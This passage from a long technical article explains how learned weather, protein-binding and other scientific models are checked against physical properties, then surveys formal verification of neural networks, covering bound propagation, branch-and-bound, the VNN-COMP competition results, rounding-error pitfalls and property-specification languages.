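| Monotonicity | A heavier load never makes a beam bend less | One in which no load bends the beam |
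| Limiting case | The energy of two atoms far apart is the sum of their separate energies | One that always outputs zero |
| Response to a disturbance | Heating the tropics sends waves towards the poles | One whose waves have the wrong strength |

A model that always outputs zero passes every symmetry test of this kind, because it predicts the same energy for a molecule however the molecule is rotated. It fails the last test in the table, which requires a specific response to heating the tropics.

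The spring shows how much a single property can leave open. Its exact solution stays at distance 1 from the origin, because a frictionless spring conserves energy. If the second equation contains 1.01 instead of 1, that distance varies between 1 and 1.005, which an accurate calculation would reveal. But if the programmer types 1.01 in both equations, the distance stays at 1 and the test passes, although the point is 0.1 radians ahead by t = 10. In fact, the following equations pass for any value of ω:

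dx/dt = ωy, dy/dt = −ωx

If ω is 0, the spring never moves.

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*. They consider all the rules of motion that satisfy a given list of properties and ask how far the worst of them is from the true rule. Adding a valid property can only remove candidates, but the remaining ones may still be far from the true rule. For the spring, ω can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how far a candidate can be from the true rule. Specifying how long one full cycle takes would leave two candidates in this family, which go round the circle in opposite directions. A complete list of properties would determine the motion, but Lassen and colleagues point out that testers can usually specify and check only some of these properties.

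They also propose a way to find more properties. Experts choose the physical quantities to examine, and the researchers search past data for cases where some of these quantities predict how another later changes. They then test whether a model's forecasts preserve those relations. Lassen and colleagues did this for the winter circulation of the northern stratosphere, using 772 dates from 46 winters. The learned models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu each departed from the relations in ways that ordinary forecast errors did not reveal. Relations found in past data can only cover conditions in the historical record, whereas theory can also supply properties for unobserved conditions.

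### Disturbing a steady atmosphere

Most learned weather models take the state of the atmosphere as input and predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input. These models don't solve the equations of the atmosphere, but meteorologists know those equations and can use them to work out many properties that a forecast should have.

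Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, which doesn't resemble the weather in the training data, and added a local disturbance:

1. A constant source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts nearby, along with large waves that spread to higher latitudes.
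2. A disturbance outside the tropics grew into a realistic storm system.
3. A disturbance over the tropical Atlantic grew into a realistic hurricane.
4. A change to the pressure pattern alone, in air that was otherwise at rest, produced winds that came into balance with it in about six hours.

The balance in the last experiment is called geostrophic balance. Air starts to move from high pressure to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it, so away from the equator large-scale winds blow mostly along lines of equal pressure. Pangu-Weather's developers had not programmed this rule into the model.

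These results are good evidence that the model had learned some of the atmosphere's dynamics, because a model that merely repeated familiar weather would probably have failed. But a model can respond correctly to a disturbance and still have other faults. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) examined geostrophic balance in ordinary Pangu-Weather forecasts at 12 hours, 24 hours and 5 days. As the forecasts went further ahead, the winds became too weak and increasingly inconsistent with the pressure pattern. The part of the wind that departs from the balance, which is closely connected with rising air and rain, was also unrealistically weak.

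In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) applied a larger disturbance to NeuralGCM, warming the sea surface by up to 4 °C, as the AIMIP organizers did. NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for large-scale flow with a network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Sea surface temperature rarely varies by more than 2 °C from year to year, so the larger increases were outside the range of the model's training data. NeuralGCM's changes in average temperature and rainfall resembled those of conventional climate models, but its warming at high altitude and its stratospheric winds differed.

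### Small errors and the flow of energy

In popular use, the butterfly effect means that a tiny change in today's weather can lead to a large change later. Meteorologists also use the term for a stronger claim, that smaller errors grow faster. If so, each improvement in measurement extends a useful forecast by less than the last, up to a limit that no measurement can remove. If errors of every size instead doubled every two days, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and better measurements could extend it indefinitely.

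Researchers test for this effect by running a group of forecasts, called an ensemble, and measuring how fast the members' winds diverge. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four learned or partly learned models with IFS-ENS, the conventional ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each ensemble had 50 members and ran for five days from 26 June 2021.

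In weather patterns thousands of kilometres across, the ensembles that started with less spread than IFS-ENS caught up within about 12 hours, as they should. At a scale of about 400 km, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the expected spread and never showed the rapid growth. The other three models started with about as much spread as IFS-ENS, whose spread had already reached its limit at that scale, so the experiment only weakly tests whether these three would amplify a much smaller error.

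Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues also examined how energy moves between scales by measuring the wind's energy at each scale and how it had changed after 108 hours. The Earth's rotation and the layering of the air make large-scale flow nearly two-dimensional, and in two-dimensional flow more energy passes from small eddies to larger ones than the reverse.

| Model | Energy at small scales | Change after 108 hours |
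|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS (conventional) | Realistic | Falls |
| NeuralGCM-ENS (hybrid) | Too low | Falls, but by less |
| FourCastNet 3 (learned) | Realistic | Fluctuates around zero |
| AIFS-ENS (learned) | Realistic | Rises |
| GenCast (learned) | Realistic | Rises |

The three fully learned models would have passed a test of the amount of energy and the hybrid would have failed it, but the hybrid does better on a test of the flow of energy. The researchers suggest that AIFS-ENS and GenCast accumulate energy at small scales because they generate their ensembles from random noise that is unrelated from one place to the next. The comparison used a single start date, so the result may not hold for other weather. IFS-ENS also started from its own slightly altered states, while the other models started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, so some of the energy that IFS-ENS lost at small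 scales could have been noise in its starting states.

### Correcting one variable

A warm layer of air is thicker than a cold one, so temperature affects the pressure pattern, which drives the wind. The meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues argued in 1969 that a record of temperatures could therefore be enough to recover the winds. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026) uses this idea to test four learned models.

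They started each model on 1 February 2023 and let it run for 30 days, by which time its forecast bore little relation to the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures every six hours with those from a reconstruction of the actual weather and left everything else alone. If the model had learned how temperature and wind are connected, its winds should have moved closer to the real ones. In a second experiment they replaced the winds and looked at the temperatures. The table shows how much the error fell compared with a run that received no corrections.

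| Model | Temperature error, after correcting wind | West-east wind error near the equator, after correcting temperature | Average over all pairs of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 71.3% lower | 31% lower | 52.2% lower |
| Aurora | 68.9% lower | 52% lower | 46.2% lower |
| FourCastNet V2 | 55.4% lower | 6% lower | 42.6% lower |
| GraphCast | 27.7% lower | 8.5% higher | 20.5% lower |

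Prithvi WxC and Aurora recovered some of the wind from temperature even near the equator, as Charney and colleagues had predicted. This is the most surprising result, because geostrophic balance breaks down there and many meteorologists had expected temperature to be of little use for inferring the wind. Adding realistic measurement errors to the inserted temperatures made little difference to the recovery of the wind in the three models tested this way.

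When the researchers corrected GraphCast's temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere, its predicted wind near the South Pole reached 1,895 metres per second, several times the speed of sound. When they left the top 11 levels out of the correction, its west-east winds improved at every level they examined. They suspect that the fault involves how the model represents the pole, but they haven't established the cause.

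Diggikar and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The inputs were also very artificial. After the first correction, the model received the real temperatures with winds from a failed month-old forecast, a combination that never occurs in the training data. A model that can't repair such a state may still handle ordinary states well.

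### Predicting the past

The heat equation illustrates a problem with calculating the past. Errors grow as the calculation runs backwards, and errors in the finest details grow fastest, so they ruin the calculation first. Suppose a ripple of temperature in a wall shrinks tenfold every hour. Calculated backwards, the ripple and any error in it grow tenfold every hour, so an error of 0.000001 reaches 1 in six hours. A ripple half as wide shrinks 10,000-fold in an hour, so the same error reaches 1 in an hour and a half. For a ripple a quarter as wide, it takes about 22 minutes.

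Friction and mixing also smooth out fine details in the atmosphere, so a conventional simulation run backwards should fail quickly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two networks with the same design on the same ERA5 data, one to predict the weather 24 hours later and the other to predict it 24 hours earlier.

The researchers tested both networks starting from one date in each month of 2020 and 2021. They compared the predicted and actual pressure patterns about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, after subtracting the normal pattern for the time of year, and counted a prediction as skilful while the correlation was above 0.6. The forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days and the predictions of the past for 6.5 days.

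ERA5 continually incorporates new observations, which might have made the past easier to recover. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with data from PlaSim, a simplified climate simulation that uses no observations. Networks trained on PlaSim could also predict its past, but their forecasts lasted 1.63 times as long as their backward predictions, compared with 1.40 times for ERA5.

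None of these networks showed the butterfly effect. In PlaSim itself and in ICON, a conventional weather model, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, disturbances of every size grew at about the same rate. The networks were still chaotic, because the disturbances eventually grew large.

### What coarse training data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the accurate forecasts, the successful predictions of the past and the missing butterfly effect all to coarse-graining of the training data. By this they mean removing small or fast features, or leaving out some variables. For example, training data with one snapshot a day and one value for every 100 km contain no record of how an individual thundercloud developed.

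They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a small set of equations that researchers use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and measure of error. The networks differed in whether they received the fast variables, how far apart in time their inputs and outputs were, and whether they predicted the future or the past. The table compares the two extremes.

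| | Slow variables only, longest interval | All variables, shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the slow variables | Accurate | Errors about 7 times larger |
| Predictions of the past | Skilful | Blow up |
| Small disturbances | Grow at the same rate whatever their size | Grow faster the smaller they are |
| Growth rate of tiny errors in the slow variables | 2.8 | 26.8 |

The growth rate in the equations is 21.9, so the network with complete data resembled the real system much more closely, although its forecasts were less accurate.

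This experiment also counts against the rival explanation that blurring hid the butterfly effect. A network that minimizes its average error tends to blur uncertain details, but all 12 networks minimized the same measure of error, and the effect still appeared in those with enough detail in their training data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Earlier work had used the one-hour and three-hour networks only to fill in the times between longer steps, but they ran each network on its own, without retraining it. As the step fell from 24 hours to 1, small disturbances began to grow quickly, much as they do in ICON, and the period of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

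The Pangu-Weather result is harder to interpret than the Lorenz 96 result. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the one-hour network, and every step adds some error. Part of the loss of skill may come from this accumulated error rather than from more realistic physics. The Lorenz 96 growth rates are less open to this objection because they measure how fast two runs of the same network separate, not how far either run is from the truth.

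Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. At the smallest scales, its forecasts spread further apart than is physically possible. The network also became unstable near the poles, so the main comparison leaves out latitudes above 60°. When the researchers repeated the experiment with less precise arithmetic, the forecasts separated noticeably faster, so a model could appear to pass this test because of rounding errors.

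Leaving out fine detail, or coarse-graining, can improve a forecast because a network can learn how clouds usually affect the larger weather pattern without following each one. If the network doesn't represent the clouds, errors in them can't grow and spread. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would require 10³⁰ years of data, but learned models use about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse-graining is part of the reason, along with better learning methods.

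The same explanation applies to predictions of the past. Without its narrowest ripples, the temperature of a wall can be traced back much further before errors take over. The network also estimates which earlier state, among states similar to its training data, best fits the present one, rather than running the equations in reverse. Some irreversibility remains in the data, which is why the past is still harder to predict than the future.

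### Whether a failed test reveals a fault

The 24-hour Pangu-Weather network doesn't reproduce the atmosphere's butterfly effect. Whether this is a fault depends on which function the network was meant to compute. If it was meant to estimate tomorrow's large-scale weather from a coarse picture of today's, it doesn't need the butterfly effect and does better without it. But the network is wrong, even if its forecasts are good, if it was meant to reproduce how the atmosphere responds to small disturbances.

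A simulation's governing equations determine which properties it should have. For example, many weather models use equations from which their builders deliberately removed sound waves, because sound waves take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. The absence of sound in these models is therefore not a coding error. A learned model has no governing equations, so someone has to decide which properties of the atmosphere it needs.

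Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the comparison with sound waves is limited, because small, fast processes affect the weather far more than sound does. They conclude that coarse-graining is an advantage for predicting large-scale weather days ahead but a defect for representing the physics of the atmosphere.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues are most concerned about extremes and long climate runs. Other studies have found that learned models have trouble with extremes more severe than any in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales partly cause this, but they haven't shown that they do. Ensemble forecasts also depend on how disturbances grow. If the members stay too close together, a forecaster will be too confident and may miss a dangerous possibility.

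Developers often train climate models on data averaged over 100 km and sometimes over a whole day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work on simplified systems in which learned models with missing variables responded incorrectly to an outside influence, such as added heat. Climate projections depend on getting this response right, but a good ten-day forecast doesn't test it. A developer who turns a weather model into a climate model therefore has to decide again which properties are required.

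Adding physics does not reliably restore the butterfly effect either. NeuralGCM has a conventional solver at its core and still lacks it. Restoring the effect by training on finer data could make forecasts worse, as it did for Lorenz 96.

### Altering the place where a drug binds

Property tests raise the same question in biochemistry. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand, a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that attaches to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that on one benchmark, AlphaFold3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its measured position in 80.5% of cases. The figure rose to 93.2% when the model also received the binding site's location. A model could reach such scores by learning the forces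 that hold a ligand in place or by recognizing proteins and ligands similar to those in its training data.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* describes a test of whether a model has learned the physics of binding. The test replaces the parts of a protein that hold the ligand in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which can form almost none of the same contacts. The models tested were AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. One of the proteins was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is common in the training data, and it is held in place largely by the attraction between its negative charges and positively charged parts of the protein. Without those parts, most of that attraction is gone, so a model that had learned the physics should no longer place ATP as before. The other protein, MEK1,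 was not in any of the models' training sets.

Related tests have found that structure models respond too little to changes in a protein. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold* reports "nonphysical structural invariance", meaning that the predicted shape stays the same when it should change. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted changes in shape with measured ones and found that AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 had limited accuracy, particularly for single mutations that strongly disturb the protein.

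These failures matter more for some uses than for others. A chemist may already know that a ligand binds to an ordinary protein and want to know only where it sits. A model that would leave ATP in a ruined binding site could still answer that correctly. But a chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding needs a model that responds to the mutation, and a high score on unaltered proteins doesn't show that a model will.

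## Proving that a property holds for every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input, whereas testing the network on a molecule rotated to a thousand angles leaves the angles in between unchecked. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so the checker has the exact formula for every output.

The claim to be proved has two parts. A precondition P describes a region of inputs, and a postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs. For a network f, the claim is:

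for every x, if P(x), then Q(f(x))

A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the condition P but produces an output that violates the condition Q. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Someone has to write P and Q, so the method needs at least a partial specification.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLU units. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such units and two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

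output = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

The claim is that the output never exceeds 1. The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each unit lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require a to exceed b and b to exceed a.

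Splitting the problem into two cases removes the difficulty. If a is at least b, the second unit is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is at least a, the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

A better bound can avoid the split. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. Replacing both units with that line gives

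output ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel, which can't happen in interval arithmetic because it doesn't track where each interval came from. Linear bound propagation carries straight-line bounds through a network layer by layer.

Bounding relu with a straight line doesn't always give the tightest bound on a network's output. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, the network relu(a − b) + b outputs the larger of the two, so it can't exceed 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, and the straight line gives (a + b + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. Treating a > b and a ≤ b as separate cases brings the bound down to 1.

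### How the cases multiply

Each ReLU unit is either on (its input is positive) or off, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Suppose a network contains ten copies of relu(a − b) + b, each with its own inputs, and adds up their outputs. The true maximum is 10. Bound propagation alone gives an upper bound of 15, which falls by 0.5 for each unit the verifier splits into on and off cases.

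| Claim about the sum | Units to split | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 | 0 | 1 |
| At most 12.5 | 5 | 32 |
| At most 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

A person would notice that the ten parts don't interact and check two cases for each. The layers of a real network mix their inputs, so its parts can rarely be checked separately.

Verifiers combine the two ideas in a method called branch-and-bound. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound doesn't prove the claim, the verifier splits on one unit or cuts the input region in two, then bounds each part. It discards every part where the bound proves the claim and splits the others again. This helps because a claim with some slack needs far fewer cases than an exact one, as the table shows.

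Many units also need no split. If a is between 0.8 and 0.9 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, then a − b is always positive and the unit is always on. Smaller input regions leave more units fixed like this, which makes it easier to prove that a property holds throughout the region.

No known method avoids the explosion in the worst case. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so it belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. For a set of test problems, Edoardo Manino encoded logical formulas about true-or-false variables as networks with a single hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula, so a fast verifier would also quickly determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

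### Collision avoidance as the founding case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

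Three hundred ReLU units, each either active or inactive, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The verifier Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets a ReLU unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it goes. It splits a unit into cases only when it has to, and often it never has to. Katz and colleagues could therefore handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

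There were properties to prove because the networks were a compact replacement for a large table of advice that engineers had already worked out for the system. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software formulated the properties. Property 3, for example, requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. It doesn't specify which way to turn, so a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it.

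Some of the original proof attempts took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition for verifiers, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. A counterexample is useful because it gives the exact measurements of an encounter in which the network breaks the property.

### What verifiers can handle now

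VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification, has run every year since 2020. In 2025, the main track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 11 teams and 24 sets, containing 3,373 claims (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 claims (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

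| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the advice in given encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded error, or a larger output for a larger input | 194 of 194 |
| Power-grid networks | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical and operating limits | 68 of 69 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 18 of 18 |
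| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after changes to pixels | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after changes to pixels | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers in the competition, but some of the claims to be proved about it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their designers shrank the competition's transformers to two or three layers to make verification possible.

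Much of the success comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bound propagation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true claims about ACAS Xu.

The shares in the table don't estimate the chance of settling a new claim, because the people who proposed each set chose what went into it. For the transformers, they removed images whose claims a simple method could already prove. One entrant tested six image classifiers on all 10,000 images in their test sets, which gives a fairer estimate. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 claims, and on 14% for the classifier with the most timeouts.

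### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks because it needs only their outputs. The user adds random noise to an image many times, has the network label each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. This vote is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it rather than to the network alone.

A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the shares of the vote can't change much. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning label. Then no change to the image smaller than

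R = σ · z(p)

can alter the result, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The network can't label every possible noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If the network labels all 300 copies in a sample "dog", the arithmetic for error-free test records gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. With σ = 0.25, R is then 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. With 3,000 copies, all labeled "dog", R rises only to 0.77. The arithmetic assumes independent random samples, which is safe here because the user generates the noise, but doubtful for future patients or streets.

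Whether 0.58 is enough depends on the size of the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a small photograph by 1/255, one step of brightness, amounts to a distance of 0.22, which the guarantee covers. The same change to the 150,528 values of a VGG16 input amounts to 1.52, well beyond the guaranteed distance. Noise also makes images harder to recognize, so a larger σ can reduce accuracy.

Several entrants in the competition use sampling too. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, switches to a method called conformal prediction for larger networks, and its developers note that the guarantees are then only probabilistic.

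### Proofs about exact numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds at every step. A proof about the first can fail for the second. Take a network with one unit and an input x between 0.5 and 1:

output = relu(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.5. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, so the program outputs 0 and the proved claim is false for every input.

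Training would almost never produce such parameters, but an attacker could choose them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors, hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off. A verifier that ignores rounding can't detect these backdoors. Jia and Rinard devised a search for inputs on which the running program breaks a property that a verifier has proved in exact arithmetic. A verifier can also report violations that don't occur in the running program. Some counterexamples from past competitions disappeared when the network ran in floating point.

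The competition's rules used to add to the confusion by accepting counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organizers recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points but no longer counted against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on it.

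A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. To do this, it needs the order of the operations, which the ONNX file format doesn't specify. Software for graphics processors may also switch between different algorithms for the same layer. Verifiers for ordinary software could in principle analyze the code that runs, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools scale poorly to code this large.

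A safety margin can also extend a proof about the model to the code that implements it. Valot and colleagues allowed the output of the code on a helicopter to differ from the frozen model's by up to 0.008. If a verifier proved that the model's output always stays at least 0.01 inside its limit, the output of code within that tolerance would stay inside the limit too. This works only if the tolerance holds for every input in the region, but Valot and colleagues checked it on 4,288 inputs.

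### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs optimized for speed, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition lost points for giving an incorrect answer or for failing to support an answer with a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalized answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
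| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's total looks worse than it is. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out, and anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it once. A false proof is more dangerous because it is discovered only if someone else finds a counterexample.

Two sets of problems in the competition test whether tools produce false proofs. Manino knew the answers to his logic puzzles beforehand. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench with counterexamples designed to be hard to find, and the team's own tool received its only penalty on that set.

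Other sets can't reveal a false proof. ACT reported proving all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have done well. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt its 200 proofs. SobolBox got full marks on two sets, even though it only samples outputs and searches for extremes, and its developer states that its proofs are unsound.

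The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, received no penalties. That is a good record, but it covers a few thousand claims and is therefore still test evidence, which verification was supposed to improve on.

Nobody has to trust a verifier if it produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In the two-unit example, a counterexample with a at least b would need a − b to exceed 1. The certificate would list two facts about the inputs, a ≤ 1 and −b ≤ 0. Adding them gives a − b ≤ 1, a contradiction. A second short list covers the case where b is larger. The checker only has to add inequalities and confirm that the cases cover the whole region.

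The verifier Marabou produces certificates like this for networks with ReLU and similar units. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which reintroduces rounding errors. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language suited to proving programs correct. It uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. The organizers of VNN-COMP aim to make certificates mandatory in the long term.

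### Stable answers and right answers

About two thirds of the claims in the main track concern local robustness, the property that inputs close to a given one get the same answer. A proof of this covers far more inputs than testing could. If each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph may rise or fall by one step of brightness, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of the picture, but they all look alike. The variation is also small in one set of claims about indoor scenes, where the camera may move by only a hundredth of a millimetre.

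A robust network can still give wrong answers. Networks that were trained to detect Covid-19 but learned to tell adults from children could have been perfectly robust to small changes in a scan. When people already know what a test photograph shows and the network labels it correctly, a robustness proof shows that the network also labels every nearby image correctly. For a new photograph, the proof shows only that small changes won't alter the answer.

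In the competition's data, many correct labels could not be proved robust. One classifier labels 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for 66.0% when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

For sentences, a further problem is that the inputs checked may not match what people write. In the safeNLP set, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing their numbers, and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same answer. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Most points in a box probably match no sentence,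 so many of these failures may never occur in use. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, and it doesn't check the language model's output.

### Properties beyond robustness

Stronger properties tend to come from tasks people already understood. A learned database index predicts where an entry lies in sorted data, and because the data are already available, the designers can state how far off each prediction may be. The power-grid networks predict settings for generators, and engineers know that the power flowing into each point of a grid must equal the power flowing out. The proofs bound the worst violation of such constraints, but they don't show that the network achieves its purpose of finding the cheapest settings.

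Some properties must hold for every possible input, not just within small regions. One set of 12 claims is about networks that certify a controller as safe, where the property must hold in every state the system can be in. The winner proved six of the claims and refuted the other six. These networks have two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters.

Other properties compare two runs, as metamorphic relations do. A verifier can treat two copies of a network as one larger network, feed the second copy a molecule turned by 90°, and try to prove that the energies always agree. The 2026 competition included 50 similar claims, that outputs of the ACAS Xu networks change in a consistent direction as an input changes. Four tools refuted all 50. The networks are at fault only if their advice should change that way, which verification can't establish.

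### Languages for writing properties

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have focused on faster verifiers and neglected the languages used to state properties. The standard language, VNN-LIB, could describe only one network at a time, so users had to merge networks by hand to compare two runs. Robustness can be defined in one line, but stating it for a network with 792 inputs took a couple of thousand lines. Users also had to negate each property themselves, because VNN-LIB required a description of the counterexample. Because the language had no formal definition, nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly.

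They also complain that a counterexample can be meaningless. Suppose a network takes a yes-or-no answer as input, coded as 1 or 0. Listing the allowed values separately slows the verifier down, so people usually let the input be anything from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) fixes several of these faults. The new version allows several networks in one claim, requires users to declare the type of number they mean, and has a formal definition that the researchers checked with a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The meaning of a network's operations still depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition yet.

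*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, connects a property of a network to a property of the system around it. Their example is a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. A network receives the last two sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts the car's sideways speed. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

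They prove this in a proof assistant for any controller that meets one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, it must satisfy

−1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25

Twice the current reading minus the previous one is roughly where the car will be next if it keeps moving as before, so the condition makes the controller steer the car back towards the centre.

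The network itself doesn't work in metres. It receives readings rescaled from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The Vehicle compiler makes this conversion and produces two queries for Marabou, one for each way of breaking the condition. The first asks for inputs x₀ and x₁ and an output y with

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75

An engineer could hardly tell from this line that it concerns a car leaving a road, or notice a wrong number. In Vehicle, the engineer writes and reads the condition in metres, and Vehicle's compiler also turns it into a training objective.

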